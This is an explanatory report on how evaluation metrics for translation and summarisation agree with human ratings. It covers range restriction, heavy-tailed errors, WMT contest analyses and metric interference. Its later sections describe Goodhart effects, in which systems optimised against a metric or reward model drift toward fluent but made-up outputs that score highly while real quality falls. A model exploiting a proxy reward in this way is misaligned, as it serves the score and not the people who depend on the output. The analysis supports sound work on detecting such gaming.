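The overlap doesn't vanish for every joint distribution. *Tail Dependence of Factor Models* (Malevergne and Sornette, 2002) treats a stock's return as a multiple of the market's return plus independent noise, much as a metric can be treated as quality plus error. Whatever the distribution of the noise, the overlap between the extremes of the two returns shrinks to zero if the market's return has a normal distribution, or any other whose tail falls faster than a power law.

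A power law makes extreme values much more common. If the tail has an exponent of 3, values beyond 20 are one eighth as common as values beyond 10, however far out one goes. When quality and error both have such tails with the same exponent ν, the overlap between the highest scores and the highest quality approaches a fixed value:

overlap = 1 / (1 + (scale of error / scale of quality)^ν)

With an exponent of 3 and errors half as large as quality, this is 1 / (1 + 1/8), or 89%. Two metrics with independent errors of that size would also share 89% of their top cases, because only extreme quality is likely to put a case at the top of both lists. The overlap approaches 100% if quality has the heavier tail and zero if the errors do. The overlap also persists with some other distributions, including Student's t-distribution, which looks like a normal distribution with heavier tails.

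Heavy-tailed errors can weaken agreement among top-scoring cases more than normally distributed errors do. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, modelled a measure as a goal plus an independent error and examined how the measure and goal correlate among the cases with the highest measured scores. When the goal and error are both normally distributed, the correlation falls to zero very slowly as selection becomes stricter. When the goal has an upper limit and the error follows a power law, the correlation becomes negative before it returns to zero. A poor case needs a larger error than a good one to reach the top group, and with a power law, the larger the error it needs, the further its score tends to exceed the cutoff. As selection becomes stricter, the selected cases' average goal value first rises and then falls back to the average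 for all cases.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that when errors are heavy-tailed, selecting too small a share may be counterproductive. Their rule of thumb gives a minimum share of 49% for a measure that correlates with the goal at 0.9, and 14% at 0.99. These limits seem too strict for general use. In one of their own examples, where the goal also followed a power law, the rule would have set the limit at one case in 256, but the harm began only at around one in four million.

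These results assume that the errors don't depend on quality. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops that assumption and gives an example in which large errors tend to occur where the goal's true value is low, so the worst cases get the highest measured scores. A translation metric might behave a little like this if it rewarded fluent text and the worst translations were fluent but made up.

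The shape of the tail is hard to estimate because few cases lie in it. A team that uses one metric to choose from thousands of outputs should therefore have people check some of the outputs it selects, rather than assume that a correlation measured on ordinary outputs still holds.

### Has the metric changed, or only the range?

A correlation can fall among the best systems even if the metric is as accurate as before, because the differences it must detect are smaller. It can also fall because the metric makes larger errors on these systems, and only this second cause is a fault in the metric.

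A metric's ranking becomes less trustworthy when the systems are closer together or the errors in their scores are larger. If each system's score has an error with a standard deviation of 5, the metric puts two systems that are 10 points apart in the right order 92% of the time. For two systems that are 3 points apart, this falls to 66%. If the standard deviation also doubles to 10, it falls to 58%.

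The remedy depends on the cause. If the differences between systems have shrunk, a larger test set may help. Four times as many items would halve the random part of the error, and if all of the error were random, the 66% would rise to 80%. If the errors have grown because the metric consistently misjudges something that good systems do, the team needs another metric, because adding items would only give a more precise estimate of the mistake.

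The correlation alone can't tell the team which problem it has, but the residuals can. A residual is the difference between a metric's actual score and the score one would expect from the human rating. The team fits a line that predicts the metric's scores from the human ratings over the full range, divides the outputs into bands by human rating, and calculates the standard deviation of the residuals in each band. Here are invented results for two metrics, assuming that the human ratings are accurate:

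| Band | Spread of quality | Metric A: residuals | Metric A: correlation with quality | Metric B: residuals | Metric B: correlation with quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 10 | 5 | 0.89 | 5 | 0.89 |
| Top | 3 | 5 | 0.51 | 10 | 0.29 |

Both correlations fall sharply, but only metric B has become less accurate.

The same check on the Galen recipes suggests that the weaker agreement among better translations isn't caused by BERTScore getting worse as translations improve. Its residuals had a typical size of 0.6 points for the 24 better translations and 1.5 points for the six failures. Zainaldin and colleagues' conclusion that automatic metrics "cannot discriminate among good translations" is still sound practical advice for these texts.

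The slope of the line also needs checking, because a metric can fail by responding less to real differences. Each additional point of expert score corresponded to 0.055 more points of BERTScore across all the recipe translations, but only 0.037 among the better 24. The flatter slope lowered the correlation while the smaller residuals raised it, so the predicted 0.42 closely matched the observed 0.41 partly by luck. With only 24 translations, the difference in slope could be due to chance. For *On Mixtures*, the residuals around that text's own line were about 1.0, larger than among the better recipes, but much of this came from differences between passages.

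The team should form the bands from human ratings, not from the metric's own scores. A high score on a metric is partly luck, as in the best-of-100 example, so selecting systems by that score also selects for the errors that raised it. In an example by Hunter and colleagues, true scores and errors were uncorrelated among all applicants but correlated at −0.47 among those selected on the test. For the same reason, they warn against estimating a test's reliability from the people it selected. To correct a correlation for both range restriction and measurement error, a team should first undo the range restriction and then use the selection metric's reliability in the full set.

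Noise in the human ratings also enters the residuals. If it is equally large in every band, it hides part of any change in the metric's errors. If raters disagree more about good translations than bad ones, the metric will seem to get worse at the top even when only the ratings have become noisier. Having several people rate the same outputs in each band shows how large this noise is. A standard deviation estimated from only five systems is also uncertain by about a third, so a team with 20 systems can detect only a large increase in errors among its top five.

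## Do real metrics disagree more at the top, or in any narrow range?

Metrics disagree more in any narrow range of quality, not only among the best outputs. Most studies that found extra disagreement at the top also changed the range, the number of cases or how the cases were selected, and any of these changes can lower agreement by itself. A few results do suggest that metrics really are weaker at the top, partly because good translations differ in small errors that both people and language models find hard to judge.

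### Disagreement about high-scoring summaries

Peyrard (2019), in *Studying Summarization Evaluation Metrics in the Appropriate Scoring Range*, argued that researchers were testing summary metrics on the wrong summaries. The available human ratings came from the TAC-2008 and TAC-2009 contests, and newer systems produced better summaries than most of the contest systems had. On the contest summaries, five metrics looked about equally good, with Kendall correlations of 0.35 to 0.40 with human ratings.

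ROUGE-2 counts the word pairs that a summary shares with human-written references, and ROUGE-L uses the longest sequence of words they have in common. ROUGE-WE also gives credit for words with similar meanings, JS-2 compares how often each word pair occurs, and S3 is trained to match human ratings.

Peyrard had no human ratings of better summaries, so the study could only test whether the metrics agreed with one another. Peyrard used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters and recombines the best candidates, to search for summaries that scored highly on one metric at a time. For each metric and topic, the algorithm produced 400 summaries, ranging from random to nearly the best possible, for a total of 160,523 after removing duplicates. Peyrard then selected those that beat LexRank, a common baseline, on at least one metric.

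| Metrics | Whole range | Human-rated summaries | High-scoring summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-2 and JS-2 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.28 |
| ROUGE-WE and S3 | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.13 |
| ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L | 0.71 | 0.53 | −0.19 |
| ROUGE-L and JS-2 | 0.65 | 0.49 | −0.27 |
| Average of all ten pairs | 0.75 | 0.63 | −0.06 |

Six of the ten metric pairs were negatively correlated on the high-scoring summaries. If the metrics rank good summaries so differently, at least some must also differ from human judgement on those summaries, but the old ratings can't show which.

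Peyrard thought that neither a narrower range nor a smaller sample could explain the fall. The high-scoring summaries covered 38% of the full range of scores, compared with 35% for the human-rated ones, and there were about 102 per topic, compared with 50. But the width of a range doesn't show how the scores are spread within it. If most of the high-scoring summaries scored only slightly above LexRank, their scores could have a much smaller standard deviation than those of the human-rated summaries.

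Peyrard also measured how often an improvement on one metric is an improvement on all of them. For a given summary, N is the number of summaries that score higher on at least one metric, and F is the number that score higher on every metric. If the metrics agreed perfectly, F/N would be 1. Across 5,000 randomly chosen summaries, F/N fell quickly as a summary's average score rose. Peyrard concluded that reporting several metrics together no longer gives a robust measure of progress once systems are good.

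### Bands of equal width

Bhandari, Gour and colleagues (2020), in *Metrics also Disagree in the Low Scoring Range*, repeated the analysis with a fairer comparison. They used a sample of Peyrard's summaries and generated new ones for nearly 11,000 articles from CNN/DailyMail, a collection of news stories with short summaries. They compared six metrics, including BERTScore. For each article, they averaged each summary's six scores and divided the range of these averages into three bands of equal width.

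| Kendall correlation | Full range | Bottom band | Middle band | Top band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAC, BERTScore and ROUGE-1 | 0.57 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| TAC, average of all 15 pairs | 0.67 | 0.28 | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| CNN/DailyMail, BERTScore and ROUGE-1 | 0.72 | 0.38 | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| CNN/DailyMail, average of all 15 pairs | 0.72 | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.37 |

Agreement was much lower in every band than over the full range. It was highest in the top band on TAC and in the middle band on CNN/DailyMail. But when Bhandari and colleagues removed the bottom band and then the middle one, agreement fell steadily, as it had for Peyrard. On TAC, the correlation between BERTScore and ROUGE-1 (a metric based on shared single words) fell from 0.57 to 0.49 and then to 0.29. The metrics agreed even less in the bottom band, but someone who saw only those three numbers would conclude that they fail at the top.

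They also showed that F/N is misleading, by replacing every metric score with a random number. The ratio still fell as the average score rose. A simple case shows why. Suppose two metrics are unrelated, and the chosen summary has the same percentile on both:

| Percentile of the chosen summary | Beaten on at least one metric (N) | Beaten on both (F) | F/N |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20th | 96% | 64% | 0.67 |
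| 50th | 75% | 25% | 0.33 |
| 80th | 36% | 4% | 0.11 |

These metrics agree equally badly at every score level, but F/N falls by a factor of six as the average score rises. It falls because few summaries beat a good summary on both metrics, while many can still beat it on one. When Bhandari and colleagues counted worse summaries instead of better ones, F/N rose with the average score, for both real and random scores.

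For each of the three bands, Bhandari and colleagues averaged only the statistically significant correlations, which raises the averages, especially in bands with few summaries. They also formed the bands from the average of the same six metrics, which creates negative correlations, much as admitting students on the sum of two tests does. If all pairs of the six metrics correlated equally, their correlations would approach −0.20 as the band narrowed, however well the metrics agreed overall. The low figures in all three bands therefore exaggerate the disagreement somewhat. The comparison between bands is more trustworthy because the same effect applies to each.

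Factors other than the range also affect agreement. Bhandari and colleagues found that metrics agreed less when the reference summary used many words that were not in the article. All the generated summaries consisted of sentences copied from the article, so none could match such a reference closely.

### A selection rule that creates disagreement

Another possible explanation is that Peyrard's selection rule, which kept any summary that beat LexRank on at least one metric, lowered the correlations by itself. Neither paper tests this.

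Suppose two unrelated metrics each pass half of all summaries. The four possible results (both pass, only the first, only the second, neither) are equally common. Keeping only the summaries that pass at least one metric removes the last group. Among the rest, a summary that fails one metric must have passed the other, so the two results correlate at −0.5. If each metric passes only 10% of summaries, the correlation is −0.9.

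Peyrard's metrics were closely related, so the effect must have been smaller. If scores are normally distributed, the Kendall correlation of 0.71 between ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L corresponds to a Pearson correlation of 0.90. Peyrard kept about 6% of the summaries. By the range restriction formula, keeping the top 6% on one of two such metrics would lower their correlation to 0.62. Keeping the 6% that pass a common threshold on at least one of the metrics would lower it to about 0.38.

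The rule could therefore explain a good part of the fall but probably not the negative correlations. This calculation is rough because it uses two metrics instead of five and assumes that scores are normally distributed, which real scores aren't. The way Peyrard generated the summaries may explain some of the rest. The search improved each summary on only one metric, so a very high ROUGE-L score may come from features that raise only ROUGE-L. Peyrard acknowledges that future systems may not produce the same mix of summaries.

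A better test would select good summaries by human ratings instead of by the metrics under comparison. Both papers call for more human judgements.

### The best translation systems

Agreement between translation metrics and human ratings fell similarly in the 2019 WMT metrics contest. The organisers ranked the systems by human score and recalculated each metric's correlation as they removed the worst systems one by one. For English–German, the correlation between human scores and BLEU, a metric based on short runs of shared words, was 0.97 over all 22 systems, below 0.5 for the top ten and negative for the top four. The organisers concluded that BLEU was no longer reliable for judging the best systems. Metrics' correlations with human scores trended downward in seven of 18 language pairs.

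Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2020), in *Tangled up in BLEU*, doubted that high quality was the cause. The best systems were close to human translators in four language pairs, so if high quality were the cause, the correlations should have fallen in all four. They fell for German–English and English–German, but stayed the same for English–Russian and rose for English–Chinese. They also fell for English–Kazakh, where even the best systems were far from human quality.

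The original analysis also reduced the number of systems at each step, and correlations from few systems are very unstable. Mathur and colleagues instead used a rolling window of fixed size, starting with the worst four or eight systems and moving up one rank at a time. The correlations did not consistently rise or fall with system quality. For German–English, BLEU correlated perfectly with the human scores for the systems ranked second to fifth. Replacing the fifth system with the first changed the correlation from 1 to −1.

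Such a swing can easily arise by chance in small samples. If two normally distributed scores are unrelated, a sample of four systems is as likely to give a correlation near 1 or −1 as one near 0. With eight systems, a correlation has to exceed about 0.71 to be significant at the 5% level. The rolling windows therefore don't show that the metrics work equally well at every level. Mathur and colleagues say that the typical 10 to 15 systems per language pair are too few for this method to settle the question.

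### Very bad systems that inflate correlations

Part of the fall in correlation comes from how high it was to begin with. A single very bad system can produce a high correlation, since almost any metric will give it a low score. Suppose a metric is unrelated to human scores across 20 systems, and a twenty-first system is 10 standard deviations below the average of the rest on both. The correlation over all 21 is then 10² / (21 + 10²), or 0.83.

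To find such outliers, Mathur and colleagues measured how far each system's human score was from the median. They divided this distance by a typical distance from the median, scaled to match a standard deviation for normally distributed scores, and removed systems with a result above 2.5. They used medians because the outliers themselves distort the mean and the standard deviation. For English–German, this removed two of the 22 systems:

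| Metric | Correlation with human scores, all systems | Without the two outliers |
|---|---|---|
| YiSi-1 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| chrF | 0.98 | 0.88 |
| BLEU | 0.97 | 0.81 |
| YiSi-2 | 0.92 | −0.01 |

YiSi-2 compares a translation with the source text instead of a reference. Its correlation of 0.92 would normally count as strong evidence of validity, but it came entirely from the two bad systems. These outliers also made BLEU look nearly as good as YiSi-1. Rank correlations are less sensitive to outliers. Over all 60 translations of Galen, for instance, Zainaldin and colleagues found a Pearson correlation of 0.75 between BERTScore and the expert scores but a Spearman correlation of only 0.43.

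Removing outliers can also make a metric look better than it is. In the Gujarati–English data, most metrics scored one very bad system too highly. Removing that system raised BLEU's correlation from 0.83 to 0.97 and YiSi-2's from −0.57 to 0.82. Scoring a very bad system too highly is a serious fault, so a team should report the correlation both with and without outliers.

### Near-perfect translations

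Individual translations provide far more data than systems do. *Can Automatic Metrics Assess High-Quality Translations?* (Agrawal, Farinhas and colleagues, 2024) used English–German data from WMT's 2023 contest, in which professionals had marked errors under the MQM scheme. It defined a translation as high-quality if its score was above −5, which means it had no major errors. It measured how well each metric ranked translations of the same source text, first among all translations and then among only the high-quality ones, using random subsets of the larger group to keep the sample sizes equal.

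| Metric | Correlation with human scores, all translations of the same source | High-quality translations only |
|---|---|---|
| GEMBA-MQM | 0.46 | 0.37 |
| MetricX-23 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| xCOMET-XL | 0.46 | 0.25 |
| COMET | 0.46 | 0.20 |
| chrF | 0.27 | 0.14 |

All the metrics did worse on the high-quality translations. Range restriction must account for some of this, because the human scores for these translations were all between −5 and 0, and many were tied. Agrawal and colleagues also give both as possible reasons.

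Range restriction alone would not explain why some metrics fell so much further than others. GEMBA-MQM, xCOMET-XL and COMET all started at 0.46, so the formula would predict roughly the same lower value for all three. They fell to 0.37, 0.25 and 0.20 respectively. The formula is only approximate for rank correlations with many ties, but the gap suggests that the metrics differ in how well they judge good translations.

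Ties may explain part of that gap. GEMBA-MQM prompts GPT-4 to list errors and calculates a score from them, so it can give two error-free translations the same score. COMET predicts a continuous score, so it will nearly always rank one above the other, which adds noise when the human scores are equal.

GEMBA-MQM did best on high-quality translations overall, but it often found no errors in GPT-4's own translations where human annotators found some. A team using it to compare GPT-4 with other strong systems could therefore get a biased result.

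### Are some metrics better at the top?

According to Mathur and colleagues, however, Fomicheva and Specia's *Taking MT Evaluation Metrics to Extremes* (2019) found that metrics were better at telling apart high-quality translations than low-quality ones. This may be because good translations of a sentence tend to resemble each other and the reference, while bad ones can go wrong in many ways. The finding doesn't directly contradict Agrawal and colleagues, who compared high-quality translations with the full range of quality, not with an equally narrow range of bad translations.

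Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior — and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?*, found that LLM judges of emotional support disagreed most about conversations with middling scores, and less about those near either end of the scale. The closer agreement at the top is weak evidence that the judges are accurate there, because judges can share errors, and these agreed only modestly with people. On a set of human conversations, the judges' scores had a Spearman correlation of about 0.40 with human ratings. Kendall's correlation, corrected for ties, was only 0.15, which Huang and colleagues attribute to a ceiling effect in the human ratings.

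Metrics disagreed widely at the bottom of the scale in data from the WMT25 contest. Lavie and colleagues examined translations that human raters scored below 10 out of 100. Many were in the wrong language, dialect or script, such as Serbian in Latin letters when the task required Cyrillic. For each metric, the researchers chose the cutoff that best separated these failures from other translations and calculated F1, which is high only if the metric finds most of the failures and raises few false alarms.

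| F1 for detecting failed translations | English–Egyptian Arabic | English–Bhojpuri | English–Serbian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second human rater | 98% | 78% | 86% |
| Claude 4 | 77% | 61% | 73% |
| GPT-4.1 | 84% | 39% | 74% |
| COMET | 79% | 30% | 42% |
| chrF | 80% | 36% | 17% |
| Probe that sees only the source | 76% | 18% | 8% |

The Arabic figures look high because failures were so common that even the probe reached 76%. In the other two languages, the metrics differed widely on translations that a second human could usually identify as failures. Correlations between metrics in the same contest also tended to be lowest for less widely supported languages. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* names Bhojpuri, Maasai and Marathi. Metrics may simply work less well in these languages.

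A metric that gives low scores to ordinary bad translations can still fail to do the same for an unusual failure. Including very bad systems makes agreement look better only when the metrics give those systems low scores.

### What newer data add

The WMT25 contest organisers deliberately widened the range by choosing difficult source texts and having people rate only the half of the inputs on which the systems' translations differed most. This makes better use of the raters' time, but the reported agreement may be higher than a team would see on easy texts that all systems translate almost identically.

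The contest also suggests one way reference-based metrics could get worse at the top. A system that is better than the reference may lose points for not matching it. In English–Russian, English–Chinese and Czech–German, the human reference ranked in the middle of the field or lower. The average system-level agreement of chrF and BLEU with human ratings was 0.15 lower in these three language directions than in five where the reference ranked first. For GPT-4.1, which judged without a reference, it was only 0.03 lower. Part of the drop for chrF and BLEU may have another cause, since the two groups contain different languages and systems.

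Some recent studies have enough data to rule out the small-sample problem that Mathur and colleagues described. *Evaluating Communicative Success in Machine-Translated Conversation* (2026) tested how well four metrics predict whether a translated conversation achieves its purpose, using about 5,600 outputs from each of ten systems. Over all the outputs, the metrics correlated with communicative success at 0.30 to 0.53. Within each of the two strongest systems, the correlations were close to zero, with a margin of error of about 0.02 to 0.03.

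The metrics could therefore be used to distinguish weak systems from strong ones, but hardly to distinguish a strong system's successes from its failures. The sample is large enough to show that the near-zero correlations are real, but it doesn't show why they occur. Success may vary less within a strong system, and translation quality may also not be the same thing as communicative success. For example, a few wrong words can ruin a conversation if they change a date, while a clumsy translation may still get the message across.

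Other data still come from small groups of similar systems. In *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026), nine systems had average human scores between 78.6 and 90.9 out of 100. The Kendall correlation between chrF and the human ranking was 0.67 under one test condition and 0.89 under another. Nine systems form 36 pairs, so the higher correlation means that chrF put only four more pairs in the same order as the human ranking.

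The paper suggests that some metrics agree less with humans because their scores span a small part of the scale. For example, the nine averages of one version of CometKiwi spanned only 0.056. But a narrow span is a problem only if the random errors are large in comparison, since dividing all of a metric's scores by ten would narrow the span without changing the ranking.

Narrow ranges affect human ratings too. *DischargeBench* (2026) tests language models that explain hospital discharge instructions to simulated patients. Two physicians rated the quality of 70 conversations, and three LLM judges correlated with the physicians' ratings at only 0.28 to 0.29. But the physicians and the main judge gave most conversations a 4 or 5 out of 5, so they agreed closely on the level of quality even though they could not reliably rank the conversations.

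The best evidence for a weakness specific to good outputs is that language models fall further short of human agreement on minor errors than on major ones. In *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*, researchers at Apple compared the errors that people and four language models marked in the same translations. For major errors, two human annotators matched each other with an F1 of 0.45, and the best models matched the humans with an F1 of 0.43. For minor errors, the F1 was 0.33 between the humans and 0.17 for the best model.

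As translation systems improve, they make fewer major errors, so minor errors increasingly decide which system is better. A judge that is about as good as a human at finding major errors could therefore become less accurate as the systems get better, which range restriction alone would not cause. Apple tested four judges, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, and newer ones may have narrowed the gap. But the human annotators also agreed less about minor errors, and their agreement on which translations had no errors reached an F1 of only 0.10. Some of the metrics' apparent weakness at the top therefore probably comes from the human ratings.

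## What happens to agreement when systems are optimised for one of the metrics?

Developers use metrics to build systems as well as to compare them. They can use a metric to select training data, to choose among candidate translations or as the reward during training. When a system is optimised for a metric in these ways, the metric's agreement with other metrics and with people tends to weaken, because optimisation favours outputs that the metric scores too highly. Researchers call this Goodhart's law, which *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) states as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

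### Lucky errors and unfamiliar outputs

Random error is the simplest cause. As in the earlier best-of-100 example, choosing high scores also chooses errors that happened to raise them, so quality rises more slowly than the score. But if quality and error are independent and normally distributed, stronger selection never lowers average quality. Gao and colleagues call this effect of random error regressional Goodhart, and conclude that if true quality falls, either the errors have some other distribution or there is another cause.

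The other main possibility is extremal Goodhart, where optimisation leads to outputs whose scores relate differently to quality. For example, longer answers may be better throughout the training data, so the metric rewards length, and an optimised system then writes answers longer than anyone wants.

In this invented example, a translation system produces three kinds of output:

| Output | Share | Quality | Metric's score |
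|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| Good | 49% | 1 | 1 |
| Fluent but made up | 1% | 0 | 3 |

The metric is badly wrong about only one translation in a hundred, and its scores correlate with quality at 0.85.

Suppose the developer now trains the system to score highly, with a penalty for moving away from its original behaviour. The penalty is usually a weight λ times the KL divergence, a measure of how far the new distribution of outputs is from the original. The best solution multiplies each output's original probability by e^(score/λ) and rescales the results to add up to 1. A smaller λ means stronger optimisation.

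| λ | Share made up | Average score | Average quality | Correlation of score and quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1% | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.85 |
| 2 | 3% | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| 1 | 10% | 0.95 | 0.66 | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 49% | 1.93 | 0.44 | −0.76 |

The score keeps rising, while quality rises and then drops below its starting point. The correlation falls sooner than quality does, and has almost disappeared at λ = 1, where average quality is the highest in the table. A weak correlation among an optimised system's outputs therefore does not prove that the optimisation did harm.

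Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, prove a general formula for the change in average quality:

gain in quality = Cov(quality, e^(score/λ) / average of e^(score/λ))

The covariance is over the outputs of the original system, so the exponential of the score has to agree with quality. When λ is small, a few top-scoring outputs dominate this exponential, but an ordinary correlation gives those outputs little weight.

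The same formula shows why heavy-tailed errors are dangerous. An error multiplies an output's weight by e^(error/λ). For normally distributed errors with standard deviation s, this factor averages e^(s²/2λ²), which is finite. If large positive errors follow a power law, the average is infinite for every λ, because the exponential grows faster than the power law shrinks. In a large enough pool, the outputs with the biggest errors would get most of the weight, even under a heavy penalty. This fits El-Mhamdi and Hoang's earlier result that selecting too strictly can be counterproductive when errors are heavy-tailed.

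### Choosing translations by COMET

*Adding Chocolate to MINT* (Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2025) calls it metric interference when developers use the same metric, or a related one, both to improve a system and to evaluate it. Interference is direct when they use the metric to choose among finished outputs, and indirect when they use it in training the model.

To study direct interference, they had the translation model Tower-v2 write 20 candidates for each source text. A metric then chose one by minimum Bayes risk decoding, which keeps the candidate that scores best on average when the other candidates serve as references. The comparison was greedy decoding, which takes the likeliest next word at each step. These are their English–Chinese results, including BLEURT, another learned metric:

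| Metric | Greedy decoding | Chosen by COMET | Chosen by BLEURT |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMET | 87.22 | 88.38 | 87.06 |
| BLEURT | 72.89 | 72.55 | 74.33 |
| CometKiwi | 81.23 | 81.95 | 81.65 |
| xCOMET | 87.27 | 87.95 | 87.61 |
| MetricX (lower is better) | 1.40 | 1.30 | 1.29 |
| chrF | 43.23 | 39.75 | 38.91 |
| BLEU | 44.46 | 40.21 | 39.14 |

Choosing translations by COMET raised scores on most of the learned metrics and lowered them on both overlap metrics. Most of the metrics therefore favour the COMET-chosen translations, but the learned metrics have similar designs and training data, so they provide much less independent evidence than their number suggests. Choosing by COMET lowered BLEURT scores and choosing by BLEURT lowered COMET scores, though in the other three language directions tested the two rose together.

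The same effect occurred with LLM judges. On Chinese–English, choosing translations by their Prometheus 2 scores raised the average Prometheus 2 score from 3.54 to 4.06, while COMET fell from 81.58 to 80.78 and chrF from 49.80 to 46.99.

Scores for individual translations show where the disagreement comes from. Pombal and colleagues first compared the 7-billion-parameter and 70-billion-parameter versions of Tower, where neither used a metric to choose its translations. COMET and chrF changed in the same direction for more than 70% of translations. When they compared greedy decoding with using COMET to choose translations, that share fell to around 63%, and for about a third of translations COMET rose while chrF fell. Where chrF stayed the same, COMET still rose by almost 2 points on average. If COMET had not been used to choose translations, a gap that size between two systems would normally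 mean that people prefer the higher-scoring one about 95% of the time.

They found a similar shift when they compared COMET with human scores. For the same difference in human scores from other systems, a COMET-tuned Tower model had a larger COMET advantage than GPT-4 did. Tower and GPT-4 differ in more than their use of COMET, so the comparison does not fully isolate the effect of tuning.

The evidence for indirect interference is weaker. The researchers trained small Gemma models on 80,000 translations from a pool of 10 million, chosen at random or by CometKiwi, xCOMET or MetricX. For English–Chinese, filtering by each metric gave the best score on that metric. In the other three directions, filtering by CometKiwi gave the best scores on nearly every metric, including the versions of xCOMET and MetricX used as the other filters.

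### Did the translations get worse?

A fall in chrF after choosing by COMET doesn't prove that the translations got worse, because chrF also penalises good translations that are worded differently from the reference. In *Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation* by Tan, Mitani and colleagues (2025), the researchers had CometKiwi choose among up to 1,024 translations from Qwen2.5 models. Averaged over six well-supported language pairs, BLEU and chrF++ (a variant of chrF) improved up to 16 to 32 candidates and then slipped slightly. But human scores for English–Japanese, on a 100-point scale, were much higher with 1,024 candidates than with one:

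| Model parameters | One translation | Best of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 45.7 | 62.2 |
| 7 billion | 44.7 | 67.4 |
| 14 billion | 60.2 | 69.8 |
| 32 billion | 67.1 | 73.0 |
| 72 billion | 69.4 | 74.6 |

Four bilingual annotators rated only 50 segments for each model, so small differences mean little, but all five models improved.

For English–Icelandic, the learned metrics also rose steadily with more candidates, while BLEU and chrF++ fell sharply for every model except the largest. The drop reflected a real problem, because many of the chosen translations mixed in words from unrelated languages such as Chinese, which the learned metrics failed to penalise. Rising learned metrics and falling overlap metrics can therefore mean better translations in one language and worse ones in another, and someone has to read the translations to find out which.

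How the developer applies the metric may matter too. For English–Chinese, Tan and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model by reinforcement learning, with a larger version of CometKiwi as the reward. It scored 78.0 on xCOMET and 27.8 on BLEU, compared with 73.6 and 35.2 for the standard model. Choosing the standard model's best translation out of 1,024 gave a slightly higher xCOMET score of 79.1 without the large drop in BLEU, which was 35.4.

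### Automatic and human rankings at WMT

The 2024 WMT translation contest had a prominent case of metric interference. A Tower system that used COMET to choose its translations ranked first by automatic metrics on all 11 language pairs, but human judges did not rank it first on all of them. According to Pombal and colleagues, the organisers' automatic ranking combined MetricX and a version of CometKiwi rather than using COMET itself. These metrics were still too closely related to COMET to prevent the interference.

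For the 2025 contest, the organisers used a broader mix of three learned metrics and two LLM judges for most language pairs. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* warns that the results may still favour systems that use metrics to choose their outputs, and notes that some teams used the same LLM-judge method as a reward. It says the human ranking will replace the automatic one.

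The mix did reveal disagreement about the top systems. These are the English–Egyptian Arabic scores of the system in first place and of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which came eighth:

| Metric | Shy-hunyuan-MT | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| CometKiwi | 0.658 | 0.552 |
| xCOMET | 0.388 | 0.267 |
| MetricX (higher is better here) | −5.7 | −7.6 |
| Command A as judge | 76.3 | 79.5 |
| GPT-4.1 as judge | 75.0 | 84.5 |

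All three learned metrics favoured Shy-hunyuan-MT, and both LLM judges favoured Gemini. Tuning for learned metrics would produce this pattern, but the ranking doesn't show which systems were tuned, and the judges may both have preferred text by other large language models. For Bhojpuri, where the organisers used only chrF++, Shy-hunyuan-MT came 21st of 35, though it may just be weak in that language.

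Lavie and colleagues compared the metrics with the contest's human ratings and found that GPT-4.1 ordered systems more accurately than chrF on average. This gives the judges some support, but it doesn't show whether the judges or chrF were more accurate about any particular system.

Metric interference can also affect which systems people evaluate. With 36 teams, the organisers could afford human ratings for only about 18 systems per language pair. They chose these largely by automatic score, and the automatic rank became the final result for the rest. A good system with unusual wording could therefore miss the human evaluation that would have corrected its rank.

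### Correcting a score with other metrics

Pombal and colleagues propose a correction called MINTADJUST, which needs no human ratings. It works in three steps:

1. Score translations from a system that did not use the interfering metric, both with that metric and with several others.
2. Train a regression model to predict the interfering metric's score from the others.
3. For the tuned system, replace the interfering metric's actual score with the predicted one.

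If a translation has an unusually high COMET score but ordinary scores on other metrics, the prediction from those other metrics will be ordinary too. However, related metrics may also be inflated, which would inflate the prediction.

They tested the method on the 2024 contest, using chrF, CometKiwi, xCOMET and MetricX to predict COMET. They measured performance by soft pairwise accuracy, which compares two p-values for each pair of systems, one for the difference in human scores and one for the difference in metric scores. The accuracy for a pair is 1 minus the gap between the p-values, so a metric scores lower if it ranks the two systems in the wrong order, or if it ranks them correctly but with more or less statistical confidence than the human scores support. Every pair included the tuned Tower system.

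| Method | All pairs | Pairs with strong systems |
|---|---|---|
| MINTADJUST | 0.8278 | 0.6846 |
| COMET, uncorrected | 0.8277 | 0.6775 |
| Average of the other four metrics, rescaled | 0.8190 | 0.6757 |
| MetricX | 0.8219 | 0.6522 |
| chrF | 0.5958 | 0.4556 |

Over all pairs, the correction made almost no difference. It improved on COMET in seven of the 11 language pairs, but a drop from 0.81 to 0.72 for English–Ukrainian cancelled nearly all the gain. Among strong systems, it gained 0.007. About 60% of that came from Japanese–Chinese, and six language pairs didn't change. There were at most three strong rivals per language pair, so this evidence is weak.

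A version trained on all the other systems, with only reference-based metrics as inputs, did better over all pairs, at 0.8656. But this was the best of 18 versions the researchers tried on the same data, and averaging the same inputs gave 0.8457. It is clearer that switching from COMET to any single alternative would not have helped in this test, even though COMET was the metric with the known bias.

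### How far can a reward model be optimised?

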